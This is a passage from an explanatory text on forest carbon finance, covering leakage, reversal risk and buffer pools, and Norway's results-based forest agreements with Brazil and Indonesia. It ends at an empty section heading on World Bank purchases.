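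Activity leakage is easier to trace than market leakage, because the buyer knows who the scheme has stopped from clearing and can watch what they do. Market leakage is harder to trace because it involves many producers, who would have cleared some of the same land anyway. Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, conclude that no method measures market leakage reliably and cheaply for a single project.

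Economists can still estimate it from how strongly producers and consumers react to prices. For a small withdrawal from a large market, the formula is:

leakage share = e ÷ (e + |E|)

Here e is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. E is the demand elasticity, the percentage change in what consumers buy for the same price rise. E is negative, so the formula uses its absolute value, |E|.

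Suppose that e is 0.8 and |E| is 0.5, and that a new reserve takes 1,300 cubic metres of timber off a market of 100,000. A 1 per cent price rise closes the gap, because other producers harvest about 800 cubic metres more and consumers use 500 less. The leakage share is 800/1,300, or about 62 per cent, the same as 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5).

This is a simplified version of a formula from Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*. It holds only under four assumptions:

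- Consumers are equally happy with timber from elsewhere.
- All producers respond to the price in the same way.
- The reserve supplied a tiny part of the market.
- A cubic metre cut elsewhere releases as much carbon as one left standing in the reserve.

Changing the last assumption can change the answer a lot. If the replacement timber comes from forests that lose half as much carbon per cubic metre, leakage falls from 62 to 31 per cent. The size of the reserve matters less. If it had supplied a tenth as much timber as all the other forests together, leakage would be 59 per cent, because protecting a larger reserve raises the price of timber more and consumers cut back more. Small projects therefore leak proportionately more than large ones, and Murray and colleagues warn against ignoring leakage just because a project is small.

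The elasticities are uncertain. For a forest project in British Columbia, Filewod and McCarney calculated leakage of 69 per cent, but the figure ranged from 58 to 78 per cent when they varied both elasticities by a quarter. The project had recently deducted about 11 per cent for leakage.

### Vietnam's timber imports

Vietnam's forests have been expanding since 1992, partly because the country cut less of its own wood. *Forest transition in Vietnam and displacement of deforestation abroad* (Meyfroidt and Lambin, 2009) estimated that between 1987 and 2006 Vietnam shifted the extraction of about 49 million cubic metres of wood to other countries, equivalent to 39 per cent of the regrowth of its own forests. About half of the wood it imported was illegal.

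The two researchers attributed 58 per cent of the displacement to Vietnam's restrictions on using its forests, and the rest to growing exports and domestic consumption. Leakage in the strict sense, meaning displacement caused by the policy, was therefore about 23 per cent of the regrowth. That figure depends on a judgement about how much wood Vietnam would have imported without the restrictions.

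### Brazil's soya moratorium

In July 2006, trade associations whose members handled about 90 per cent of the soya from the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy soya grown on newly cleared land. Nobody paid Brazil for this, so it was not a REDD+ agreement, but it is a useful test of leakage. The ban covered the Amazon forest but not the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where much of the land is also suitable for soya.

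When clearing fell in the Amazon, some researchers believed it had moved elsewhere. Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018) reported on a study that found major increases in clearing in the Cerrado. But the two trends could have had separate causes.

In *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the ban's effect by comparing clearing before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the Cerrado, on land that was suitable for soya and land that was not. Using a grid of points two kilometres apart, they estimated that the ban had prevented 18,000 square kilometres of clearing in its first decade, plus or minus 9,000. If farmers had moved just across the border, clearing on soya land there should have risen relative to soya land farther away, but it did not. The team acknowledged that its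 method could miss leakage to more distant places.

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used a global trade model to look for distant leakage. They simulated farming from 2011 to 2016 with and without the ban:

| Effect of the ban, 2011 to 2016 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Clearing avoided where the ban was effective | 409,000 |
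| Extra clearing elsewhere in the Amazon | 104,000 |
| Extra clearing in the Cerrado | 67,000 |
| Extra clearing in the rest of Brazil | 44,000 |
| Extra clearing abroad | about 13,000 |
| Net global reduction | about 180,000 |

Leakage within Brazil was 53 per cent, and leakage abroad was about 3 per cent. Domestic leakage was high because only 10 per cent of Brazil's forest was in municipalities where companies that had joined the ban bought at least three-quarters of the soya. Little clearing moved abroad because American farmers replaced most of the lost production using existing fields. Bolivia and Paraguay, which have forest to clear, sold mainly to Europe and competed less directly with Brazil. Villoria and colleagues warn against applying the 3 per cent figure to palm oil, because oil palms grow mostly in climates that also support rainforest.

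The two studies are compatible. A statistical test can detect a surge of clearing near a border, but small increases spread over half a continent would be hard to detect this way. A trade model can add up such increases, though the total depends on the elasticities its builders put in.

Whether leakage destroys forest also depends on what land the displaced farmers move to. Moffette and Gibbs, in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, found that the ban pushed soya into the less regulated neighbouring ecosystem, but onto land that was already clear, mainly pasture. Agreements made three years later to stop buying cattle from newly cleared land did increase deforestation in that ecosystem.

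### The range of estimates

Pan, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Carbon leakage in energy/forest sectors and climate policy implications using meta-analysis*, combined 230 estimates from 46 studies of energy and forestry and put leakage in the forest sector at 39.6 per cent. At that rate, a buyer who pays $5 for each tonne reported is paying about $8.30 for each tonne saved.

Leakage estimates vary widely around the average. Filewod and McCarney report that models of reduced logging in rich countries usually find leakage of at least 70 to 80 per cent, while estimates for farm conversion in Brazil range from insignificant to almost all of the programme's gains.

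Much of this research tracks timber. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* that timber is a poor guide to carbon. Their model includes forest growth as well as the timber market. In it, logging nearly always rises elsewhere, but under some project designs the forests outside the project hold more carbon than before. This could happen if higher timber prices persuade landowners to plant trees.

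Low leakage can also be a sign that a scheme has saved nothing. If it protects land that nobody was going to use, production doesn't fall, the price stays the same and nothing leaks. Filewod and McCarney therefore treat very low leakage estimates as a reason to doubt additionality. A seller who claims to have stopped a lot of logging without any leakage should be able to explain where the timber now comes from. One good answer is that farmers or foresters are producing as much as before on less land.

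### What national accounts miss

National accounts include clearing that moves from one province to another, but not clearing that moves abroad. ART (2025), the organisation behind the TREES standard, cites lower leakage as an advantage of working with whole jurisdictions. Gosnell and colleagues expect leakage to stop being a concern once jurisdiction-wide programmes replace single projects.

Wider participation, the remedy that Santilli's group favoured, limits the clearing that trade moves abroad only if most countries are below their reference levels or have to pay for exceeding them. Suppose a country cuts its clearing by 200,000 hectares, but 50,000 of them move across the border. Its accounts still show a reduction of 200,000. The neighbour's accounts will include the extra clearing, but this costs the neighbour money only if it would otherwise have sold credits. A country that is already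 above its reference level earns nothing either way.

Leakage abroad could be large. *The transboundary displacement of deforestation under REDD+* (2018) cites an estimate that trade in wood, beef, soya and palm oil from seven countries accounted for up to 40 per cent of global deforestation.

The main standards for countries make no deduction for clearing that moves abroad. Version 2.0 of TREES deducts up to 20 per cent for leakage when a programme covers only part of a country, and nothing when it covers nearly all the forest. Guyana's credits, for example, had no deduction for leakage. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility asks countries to identify and reduce leakage risks, but the credits it holds in reserve are for uncertainty and reversals, according to its *Buffer Guidelines*.

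Private projects usually deduct little for leakage. Filewod and McCarney cite a review of 68 forest projects in which 26 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of 6 per cent. One project they examined first excluded the 87 per cent of lost production that would have gone abroad, then calculated its leakage. Developers often have some choice over the deduction, and a high one can make a project unprofitable.

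### When a reduction reverses

A protected forest can still burn, dry out, become diseased or be cleared for roads under a later government, whereas coal left in the ground does not release its carbon by itself. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years, so a company that offsets its emissions with a forest needs that forest to last a very long time.

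A country can return to its old rate of clearing without causing a reversal. Suppose its reference level is 100 million tonnes a year, and it emits 60 million in the first year and 100 million in the second. It earns 40 million credits in the first year, and after the second its forests still hold 40 million tonnes more than they would have at the reference level. If it emits 140 million tonnes in the second year instead, that gain disappears.

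This accounting is accurate only if the reference level is. If emissions from clearing would have fallen to 80 million tonnes a year anyway, the real gain in the first year was only 20 million. If the country then emits 100 million in the second year, it cancels that gain, but its accounts show no reversal.

### What a delay is worth

Carbon that a forest releases after 50 years has still spent 50 years out of the atmosphere. The value of that delay is the damage from emitting a tonne today minus the present value of the damage from emitting it later. As a share of the value of permanent storage, it is:

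value of delay = 1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + d))^T

Here g is the yearly growth in the damage done by an extra tonne, d is the discount rate, and T is the length of the delay in years. Suppose a tonne emitted today does $100 of damage, g is 2 per cent and d is 3 per cent. A tonne emitted in 50 years will do $269 of damage, which discounts to $61 today, so the delay is worth $39. A 20-year delay is worth $18. If g equals d, a delay is worth nothing.

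*The social value of offsets* (Groom and Venmans, 2022) also expresses the value of an offset as a fraction of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, then reduces it for the risk that the project fails or was never additional. LSE's summary of the work, also titled *The social value of offsets*, suggests a contract under which a developer stores 2.5 tonnes for 50 years to compensate for one tonne emitted, which values each stored tonne at 40 per cent of a permanent one. A University of Exeter press release, *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction* (2023), gives a rule of thumb of 33 per cent for a company that emits a tonne now and removes it permanently in 50 years.

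Not everyone agrees that a delay has this value. *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* describes and rejects the view that, if governments want to keep warming below a limit by a certain date, storing carbon does little to help when the carbon returns to the air before then. The disagreement is partly about aims, since a 20-year delay spares people some damage during those years but does not lower a temperature peak that is 40 years away.

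A long horizon can also make forest carbon look very expensive. Gosnell and colleagues raised the low end of their cost estimate from $6 to $206 a tonne when they extended the horizon from 100 years to 1,000. The extra $200 is the price of permanently removing the same tonne from the air with technology available from 2050. They did not discount that payment. At 3 per cent a year, $200 due in 27 years is worth about $90 today, which would lower the total to about $96.

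Temporary storage suits methane better, because methane's effect is particularly strong in the short term. Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, find that the amount of storage needed to offset methane hardly depends on the discount rate or on estimates of climate damage.

### Buffer pools

Sellers of most forest credits promise that the carbon will stay stored, and they usually insure that promise with a buffer pool. Each seller puts some of its credits into this common reserve instead of selling them. When a forest loses carbon, the administrator cancels one buffer credit for each tonne lost, so buyers can keep their credits.

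Suppose a country earns 100 million credits, puts 20 million in the buffer and sells 80 million. If a fire releases 15 million tonnes, the administrator cancels 15 million buffer credits and has 5 million left. If the fire releases 30 million tonnes, the administrator cancels all 20 million buffer credits, and 10 million of the credits sold are no longer backed by carbon in the forest.

A shared pool can cover such a loss. If ten countries each contribute 20 million credits, the pool holds 200 million, enough for one reversal of 30 million tonnes. But if seven of the countries each lose 30 million tonnes in the same drought, the losses total 210 million tonnes, more than the pool can cover.

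Standards use a risk score to set the share of credits each seller must put in reserve. Version 2.0 of TREES takes between 5 and 25 per cent, and the World Bank's facility (FCPF) takes between 10 and 40 per cent. The FCPF describes its reserves as an incentive as well as insurance, since a country that manages its risks better can sell more of its credits. But a shared pool can weaken that incentive, because a government that lets clearing rise uses up credits that other countries contributed.

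A buffer credit also makes up for a full tonne of emissions only if its reference level wasn't inflated. If half the credits in a pool exist only because reference levels were inflated, cancelling 20 million credits makes up for only 10 million tonnes.

### California's buffer pool

California caps the emissions of large polluters and lets them use credits from forests across much of the United States to cover part of what they emit. The state requires the carbon to stay in the forest for 100 years. The rules it adopted in 2015 require forest owners to put 9 to 19 per cent of their credits into a pool that covers losses outside their control. That share includes 2 to 4 per cent for fire and 3 per cent for disease and insects.

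*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, a study led by the research group CarbonPlan, checked whether these contributions were large enough. By January 2022, owners had contributed 31 million credits, including about 6 million to cover fire losses. Fires had hit six projects. The state had confirmed losses of 1.1 million credits at two of them, and the team estimated losses at the other four from maps of burn damage. The total came to between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits, which meant that in less than ten years fires had used up 95 to 114 per cent of the credits meant to cover fire for a century.

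The pool as a whole still had credits, and the administrator can use any of them for any kind of loss. But the other parts of the pool may also be too small. A single disease, sudden oak death, could require 4.7 to 9.1 million credits, or 82 to 159 per cent of the share set aside for disease and insects. These figures come from scenarios of future losses and are much less certain than the fire estimates. The study also assumed that no new projects would join. New projects would add credits, but also more forest to insure.

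One fault is that contributions to the buffer pool ignore location and the warming climate. Forests in upstate New York have the same fire ratings as forests in the dry West. The pool has continued to lose credits. *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone up* (Badgley 2023) reported losses at a project on the Colville Reservation in Washington state. *California’s shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley 2024) found that the pool lost more than 3.4 million credits in the last quarter of 2023 and another 0.97 million in the next quarter. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley 2024) reported that fires burned a record number of the programme's forests in 2024.

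California's loss rate does not apply to tropical programmes, which have different forests and rules, but they too face simultaneous losses. Heilmayr and colleagues note that clearing jumped in both the Amazon and the Cerrado in 2016 because of widespread burning during an El Niño drought. A rise in the price of beef or palm oil can also increase clearing in many countries in the same year.

California's fire ratings do not cover political risk. A new government can weaken enforcement across a whole country and so affect every state programme and private project there, as Brazil's rise in clearing after 2018 suggests. A pool that insures ten programmes in one country is therefore less diversified than it looks.

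### Alternatives to a buffer

A buyer or regulator can also deal with reversals by selling the carbon for a limited time or by making somebody replace it:

| Arrangement | If the forest disappears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer pool | The administrator cancels reserve credits | Many losses at once can empty it |
| Temporary credit | The buyer must find a replacement | Buyers pay less and may prefer other credits |
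| Yearly rent | The buyer stops paying | The owner can leave after any payment |
| Seller's liability | The seller repays or supplies new credits | The seller may refuse or go bankrupt |

Temporary credits, which the Kyoto Protocol used for tree planting, reflect most accurately how long the carbon will stay stored. On the assumptions used above, a 20-year credit should sell for only 18 per cent of the price of a permanent one, which may be too little to compete with farming.

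Rent works like the leases in Harstad's model. If emitting a tonne does $100 of damage, storing it for a year is worth about 97 cents. In the earlier example of cheap pasture, delaying clearing by a year cost the owner about 55 cents a tonne, so a rent between 55 and 97 cents would benefit both sides. On land worth $10,000 a hectare, the delay costs about $2.70 a tonne, so no rent would benefit both sides. The yearly payment per hectare that a later fund adopted is also a kind of rent.

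Liability gives the seller the strongest reason to protect the forest, if somebody can enforce it. California's forest owners sign long-term agreements, but bankruptcy can cancel their obligations. A state cannot go bankrupt in the same way, but a foreign buyer cannot easily make it pay. Under the UN rules, countries need only promote and support action against reversals. The buyer's most realistic penalty is to withhold later payments, which works only while the country still expects some.

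### When a seller leaves

A buffer pool depends on someone reporting losses. Once a seller leaves the scheme and stops monitoring, the administrator no longer knows how much of the carbon remains. If it assumes that all of it does, a government can sell its credits, leave and allow clearing without penalty. If it assumes that all of it is gone, the country in the earlier example has sold 80 million credits and left only 20 million in reserve, so other sellers' contributions have to cover the remaining 60 million.

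Fire can also end a project. Klamath East, in California's programme, burned in the Bootleg Fire of 2021. *Another buffer pool update* (Badgley, 2023) reported that Klamath East would close and that a second burned project, Warm Springs, might close too.

In theory, long commitments reduce the problem. Commitments run for 100 years under California's rules, 20 to 40 under many private standards, and 20 under the Integrity Council's rules for HFLD countries. A government that signs for a century promises on behalf of perhaps twenty later governments. Venmans and colleagues consider monitoring periods of 20 to 30 years more credible than longer ones.

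The 50-year contract based on Groom and Venmans' work at least gives the seller a date on which it can leave without breaking its promise. Leaving early still reduces the climate benefit. With damages growing at 2 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, storing 2.5 tonnes for the full 50 years compensates for about 0.97 of a tonne emitted. If the seller leaves after ten years and the forest disappears, the storage compensates for only 0.23 of a tonne.

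## Norway's agreements with Brazil and Indonesia

Norway's two largest forest agreements, signed with Brazil in 2008 and Indonesia in 2010, each offered up to $1 billion. Both broke down and later resumed. In Brazil, Norway and Germany stopped paying when a new government dismantled the Amazon Fund's committees and clearing rose. In Indonesia, clearing was falling, and the government ended the agreement because Norway had not paid.

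At the Bali conference in December 2007, Norway pledged NOK 3 billion a year (about $500 million at the time) to protect forests for an initial five years. It has since extended the commitment to 2030. Angelsen suggests that the programme also served as a "political offset" at home, a response to critics who thought an oil-producing country was doing too little about its own emissions.

### The Amazon Fund's first decade

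Brazil set up the Amazon Fund while it was negotiating with Norway, and the two governments signed their agreement on 16 September 2008. BNDES, Brazil's national development bank, manages the donations and uses them to pay for forest projects. A committee of federal and state officials and civil society groups set the fund's priorities, and a small committee of scientists certified how many tonnes of emissions Brazil had avoided.

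Norway had wanted an outside body to verify those tonnes, as other countries were demanding in the UN talks. Brazil refused, and the agreement does not mention outside verification. The two countries clashed over the issue again at the UN climate conference in Doha in 2012.

The table applies the fund's ten-year average, updated every five years, to the yearly PRODES figures, in square kilometres.

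| Years of results | Ten years averaged | Reference level | Average clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 1996–2005 | 19,600 | 10,700 |
| 2011–2015 | 2001–2010 | 16,500 | 5,600 |
| 2016–2020 | 2006–2015 | 8,100 | 8,700 |
| 2021–2025 | 2011–2020 | 7,100 | 9,200 |
| 2026 | 2016–2025 | 8,900 | 3,335 (preliminary) |

In the first decade, Brazil's clearing stayed far below its reference level. The level then fell as the years of low clearing entered the average, which made the rule much stricter. The level for 2026 is higher again because the average now includes the heavy clearing of 2019 to 2022. A country that allows more clearing for a few years can therefore earn more when it reduces clearing again.

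Norway paid less than the formula allowed. It based its transfers on the fund's financial needs and the attested reductions, which Angelsen interprets as paying whichever amount was lower. He calls the arrangement "receipt-based" because, in practice, the fund's spending determined the size of the transfers. The transfers were small at first because BNDES was used to larger projects and had to negotiate a contract with each applicant.

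Norway's payments to the Amazon Fund later grew. By September 2015 it had paid more than $900 million and expected to reach the full $1 billion by the end of the year, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway Pays One Billion Dollar to Brazil for Reduced Deforestation* (2015). BNDES had by then approved 75 projects worth $546 million, leaving much of the money unspent. NICFI's *The Amazon Fund is re-activated* (2023) puts Norway's payments from 2009 to 2018 at NOK 8.3 billion. Over the same period, Germany paid about €55 million through KfW, its state development bank. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, gave a much smaller amount.

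Most of the fall in Brazil's forest clearing came before Norway's payments. Clearing dropped by more than half between 2004 and the signing of the agreement, and Angelsen describes the deal as partly a reward for past performance. Brazil had perhaps the best satellite monitoring in the developing world, and a president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whose politics suited Norway's centre-left government.

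Norway has claimed a larger share of Brazil's reduction than its payments would cover at the customary price of $5 a tonne. The Norwegian government's *Climate, environment and food security* says that Norway financed about 12 per cent of the reduction of 4.3 billion tonnes, or some 516 million tonnes. It puts Norway's contributions at NOK 8.8 billion, roughly $1.2 billion. At $5 a tonne, that would buy 240 million tonnes, less than 6 per cent of the total. The 12 per cent figure implies a price of about $2.30 a tonne.

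### The freeze of 2019

Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. His environment minister, Ricardo Salles, said he had found irregularities in the fund's contracts with non-governmental organisations, and proposed using some of the money to compensate landowners inside protected areas. Norway and Germany rejected both the accusation and the plan. In April Bolsonaro signed a decree abolishing many government councils, and at the end of June it abolished the fund's two committees.

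Without the Amazon Fund's two committees, nobody could set its priorities or confirm its results. In August Norway withheld a payment of NOK 300 million, about $33 million. A few days earlier, Germany had suspended €35 million for forest projects outside the fund. Bolsonaro told Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, to take the money and reforest her own country.

The Brazilian government could fairly say that it had the right to reorganise a Brazilian fund. The donors could answer that they had agreed to pay into a fund with those committees, and that Brazil had changed it without their consent. *Norway renews rainforest support in the Amazon* (newsinenglish.no, 2023) also attributes Norway's decision to Bolsonaro's disregard for the effects of deforestation on the climate.

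BNDES kept paying for projects it had already approved but took on no new ones, and more than R$3 billion remained unused. Annual clearing rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year ending July 2018 to 10,100 in 2019 and 13,000 in 2021, the most since 2006. The freeze evidently did not persuade the government to protect the forest.

In 2020 four opposition parties asked Brazil's Supreme Court to make the government reopen the fund. On 3 November 2022, four days after Lula defeated Bolsonaro in the presidential election, the court gave the government 60 days to do so. Lula restored the committees by decree on his first day in office, 1 January 2023. Germany promised the fund another €35 million that month.

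### Payments since the fund reopened

Norway made its next donation, of about $50 million, in December 2023. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, credited Lula with halving deforestation that year. The official figures showed a smaller fall because the PRODES year ends in July. The Brazilian Report gives a fall of 22.3 per cent for the year to July 2023, which included the last five months of Bolsonaro's presidency.

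Clearing that year was still about 9,000 square kilometres. The reference level under the fund's original rule was 7,100, so Brazil had no new reductions that qualified for payment. Norway could have counted its donation against the hundreds of millions of tonnes of emission reductions from earlier years that nobody had paid for, but Støre explained it by citing the recent improvement. Norway was in effect rewarding a government for changing direction, which is sensible diplomacy but differs from paying for emissions kept below an agreed level.

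In November 2024 Norway gave NOK 670 million after clearing fell by 31 per cent, according to Norway's Office of the Prime Minister in *Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation* (2024). Britain also signed an agreement to give the fund £80 million. The United States pledged $500 million but had signed for only $3 million of it by the end of 2023.

On 16 October 2026 Brazil's space agency, INPE, estimated that 3,335 square kilometres of the Legal Amazon were deforested in the year to July (*Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²*). This was 41.8 per cent below the previous year's 5,731 square kilometres and below the earlier record low of 4,571, set in 2012, as EconoTimes reported in *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low* (2026). The estimate leaves out the fires that spread from September during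 an El Niño drought. INPE expects to have a final figure in the first half of 2027.

Norway announced NOK 600 million ($63.6 million) for the Amazon Fund at the UN climate conference in Turkey in November, before the final deforestation figure was available. Its announcement, *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026), describes the money as recognition of a 70 per cent fall in deforestation over four years. Crítica's *Fundo Amazônia recebe nova doação da Noruega* (2026) reports that the donation will bring total donations to R$5.64 billion, of which Norway has given R$4.1 billion, or 73 per cent. Three years earlier, Norway's share was more than 92 per cent.

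Deforestation fell by 239,600 hectares from the previous year. At the fund's carbon density of 132.3 tonnes of carbon per hectare, that is 116 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth about $580 million at $5 a tonne. Measured against the ten-year average, as the fund's rule requires, the reduction would be worth almost $1.4 billion, and Norway paid less than a twentieth of that amount.

### Indonesia's letter of intent

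The agreement with Indonesia took longer to negotiate. Indonesia was the world's largest source of emissions from deforestation and damaged peatland, but at first it showed little interest in reform. The two sides also argued over indigenous rights and over which forests a ban on new clearing should cover. They signed a letter of intent on 26 May 2010. Norway offered up to $1 billion, because Indonesia considered it important to be offered as much as Brazil.

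The letter divided the work into the three phases that the UN rules also adopted that year:

| Phase | What Indonesia had to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Write a national strategy, set up a REDD+ agency reporting to the president, create an independent monitoring body and a fund, and choose a pilot province |
| 2. Policy reform | Continue that work and suspend new licences to convert peatland and natural forest for two years |
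| 3. Payment for results | Reduce emissions below a reference level and have the reduction verified |

Norway would pay Indonesia for plans and policies in the first two phases and for emission reductions in the third. Angelsen considers this agreement the most logical of Norway's four early ones, which also included Brazil, Guyana and Tanzania. It also listed in unusual detail what a foreign government wanted Indonesia to do.

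The suspension, usually called the moratorium, began in June 2011 and covered 22.5 million hectares. The government interpreted "natural forest" to mean primary forest, which excluded logged and regrowing forest covering about twice as much land. It also made exceptions for projects vital to national development, including food and energy, and let companies with existing licences continue clearing. The president renewed the moratorium every two years and made it permanent in 2019.

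Spread over the 22.5 million hectares, the whole $1 billion would have come to $44 a hectare, compared with $2,000 for cheap farmland in the earlier examples. Much of the land was too remote or too wet for anybody to want soon, so the average cost of leaving it alone was probably far below $2,000. But a district that hoped to attract a palm oil company would not have considered $44 a hectare a serious offer.

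Indonesia met the conditions of the first phase in 2013, three years after signing. A new president, Joko Widodo, then merged the separate REDD+ agency specified in the letter into an environment and forestry ministry. By the end of 2014 Norway had paid only NOK 370 million, about $62 million.

### The payment for 2016–17

In the third phase, Indonesia eventually reported that its 2016–17 emissions from deforestation and forest degradation were 11.2 million tonnes below the reference level. After an independent reviewer checked the figure, Norway accepted it in 2020 and agreed to pay NOK 530 million ($56 million, or $5 a tonne).

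Norway had not paid when Indonesia's foreign ministry announced, on 10 September 2021, that the country was ending the letter of intent. The ministry blamed a lack of concrete progress by Norway in meeting its obligation to pay. Indonesia had delivered the reduction and Norway had accepted it, so Indonesia saw the non-payment as a simple breach.

Norway replied that the two governments had still been discussing the legal arrangements for the transfer and making good progress. It did not dispute the result. By its own account, Norway was willing to pay but needed an agreement on how Indonesia's new environment fund, set up in 2019, would receive and manage the money.

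Both accounts can be true. A donor has to be able to show its parliament where aid money goes, and Indonesia could reasonably object to new conditions on money it had already earned. Norway eventually paid the same $56 million for the same tonnes of avoided emissions, which supports the view that the dispute was about how to transfer the money.

Indonesia had not given up on protecting its forests when it ended the agreement. By the government's own count, net deforestation fell by 75 per cent in 2019–20, to a record low of about 115,000 hectares. The government was in a strong position to leave because it had this record and needed very little from Norway.

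On 12 September 2022, a year after the termination, Norway and Indonesia signed a new partnership. It gives more prominence to Indonesia's own plan, under which the country's forests and other land should absorb more carbon than they release by 2030. Norway pays into the Indonesian environment fund. It made the payment for 2016–17 that autumn. In 2023 it promised another $100 million for results from the two years after 2016–17, and in 2024 it promised $60 million for results from 2019–20, which brought the total under the new partnership to $216 million.

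### A donor that must spend its budget

Angelsen uses a game between a donor and a recipient to explain a well-known reason to doubt that a donor will ever withhold money. The donor wants policy reforms, but it also wants to spend its money, because it risks a budget cut if it underspends. The recipient wants the money but dislikes the reforms, since otherwise it would have made them already.

The game has three stages:

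1. The two sides agree on a reform and a payment.
2. The recipient decides how much of the reform to carry out.
3. The donor decides how much to pay.

We can solve such a game by working backward from the last stage. Suppose the payment is $100 million and the reform would cost the recipient the equivalent of $60 million. By the third stage, the donor can no longer affect whether the reform happens. It prefers spending to underspending, so it pays either way. The recipient expects this. It gains $40 million if it reforms and $100 million if it does nothing, so it does nothing. The donor may sign the contract even if it expects this outcome, because a budget without results is better for the agency than no budget.

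Angelsen's main remedy is to make sure the donor gives something up when it pays. A fund that lasts several years lets an agency keep money it doesn't spend by December. If several countries competed for the same money, paying one that had done nothing would leave less for one that had done more. Donors can also let a third party decide whether to pay.

If the first remedy is taken literally and the donor would always rather keep its money, it will refuse to pay in the third stage even when the recipient has reformed. A recipient that expects this has no reason to reform. The threat to withhold money for failure works only if the donor also makes a credible promise to pay for success. Signing further agreements can help, since a donor known for not paying will find few partners, though Angelsen warns that repeating a game does not automatically improve the outcome. A third party with clear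 instructions is a more direct solution, because it can hold the donor to both the threat and the promise.

### The model against the record

Norway looked like the donor in the model. Angelsen writes that it had no tradition of bargaining hard and wanted to protect its reputation for giving 1 per cent of national income in aid. Erik Solheim, the politician who launched the forest programme, wrote in his memoirs that "with results-based payments I cannot see any large risk".

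The early payments to Brazil are only weak evidence for the model, because the model and the contract implied the same decision in every year until 2018. The Nordic Page's *Norway Supports Brazil’s Exemplary Deforestration Efforts* (2014) reports that clearing had risen by 29 per cent in the 2013 forest year, yet Norway announced a payment of NOK 900 million in December 2014. A donor that paid whatever happened would have done the same, but the contract also allowed the payment, since clearing of 5,891 square kilometres was still only about a third of the reference level.

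In May 2018 Norway's Auditor General, who examines government spending for parliament, reported that the forest programme was behind schedule and its results uncertain, and asked the environment ministry to manage the risks better. The ministry continued to support the programme, and that December it announced $70 million for Brazil in *Norway to pay USD 70 million to Brazil* (2018). The minister, Ola Elvestuen, said in the announcement that Brazil had achieved very good results over the decade. He called its efforts in 2017 encouraging because clearing had fallen by 12 per cent after rising for two years.

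Elvestuen was right about the trend in Brazil up to then, but this did not answer the criticism of the whole programme, which had produced few results in several other countries. Neither the trend nor the payments can show whether Norway's money had contributed to the decline in Brazil's deforestation. The announcement also came four weeks before Bolsonaro took office.

Norway did withhold money in August 2019, which contradicts the simple version of the model. But this was not a clean test of payment by results, because INPE did not publish its yearly figure until November. When Norway stopped paying, it knew that Brazil had abolished the committees, and the alerts suggested that clearing was rising. The formula would have led to the same decision three months later, since Brazil had cleared 10,100 square kilometres, more than the reference level of about 8,100.

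Refusing to pay was also easy for Norway, because the NOK 300 million was a tenth of the yearly sum it had pledged in 2007 and it had many other places to spend it. By the end of 2014 it had given NOK 1.3 billion to the UN's REDD+ programme, almost NOK 2 billion to three World Bank funds and NOK 1.25 billion to non-governmental organisations. It later signed agreements with Mexico, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Liberia. An agency can meet its spending target and still be strict with one country if others can absorb the money, so the pressure in the model is strongest when a donor has a single recipient.

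Indonesia fits the model even less well. Norway held back about 94 per cent of the $1 billion in the first four and a half years because Indonesia was slow to complete the early phases. Angelsen took this as a possible sign that Norway was becoming a tougher donor. The delay after 2020 was the opposite kind of failure, because Indonesia had delivered and Norway was still free to keep its money. The two countries had agreed on the tonnes and the price but not on the conditions for payment, and each month of negotiation made Norway's promise less credible.

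### Small payments and large policies

In both countries, domestic politics affected the forests more than the payments did. Bolsonaro's victory in 2018 ended the first period of the Amazon Fund, and a court ruling and Lula's return revived it. Lula won again on 25 October 2026, two weeks before Norway's latest gift. He beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio by 51.79 to 48.21 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), so a swing of less than two percentage points would have given Norway a different partner. Flávio Bolsonaro had promised to end illegal deforestation by 2029, but conservation experts warned that he might undo the controls that Lula had restored.

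Norway had little to offer such a government. All donations to the Amazon Fund since 2008 total R$5.64 billion. In the 2023–24 season alone, Brazil's main farm credit programme offered medium and large producers about R$364 billion in loans. Producers have to repay these loans, so the subsidy is much smaller than R$364 billion. Even so, changing the rules on who can borrow could affect far more land than the fund's whole budget.

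Indonesia's case is similar. It ended a partnership worth up to $1 billion in a dispute over $56 million, roughly what the country earns from palm oil exports in a day. The money was too small to keep Indonesia in an agreement it considered unfair, and Indonesia returned when Norway agreed to support a plan Indonesia had written itself.

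## World Bank purchases and the LEAF Coalition

Norway negotiated with Brazil and Indonesia separately, and each agreement had its own reference level, fund and conditions. Two other schemes buy results from many countries under common rules. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), which the World Bank has run since 2008, pays $5 a tonne with donors' money. The Lowering Emissions by Accelerating Forest finance (LEAF) Coalition, a group of governments and companies formed in 2021, offers at least $10.

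### How the World Bank buys a tonne

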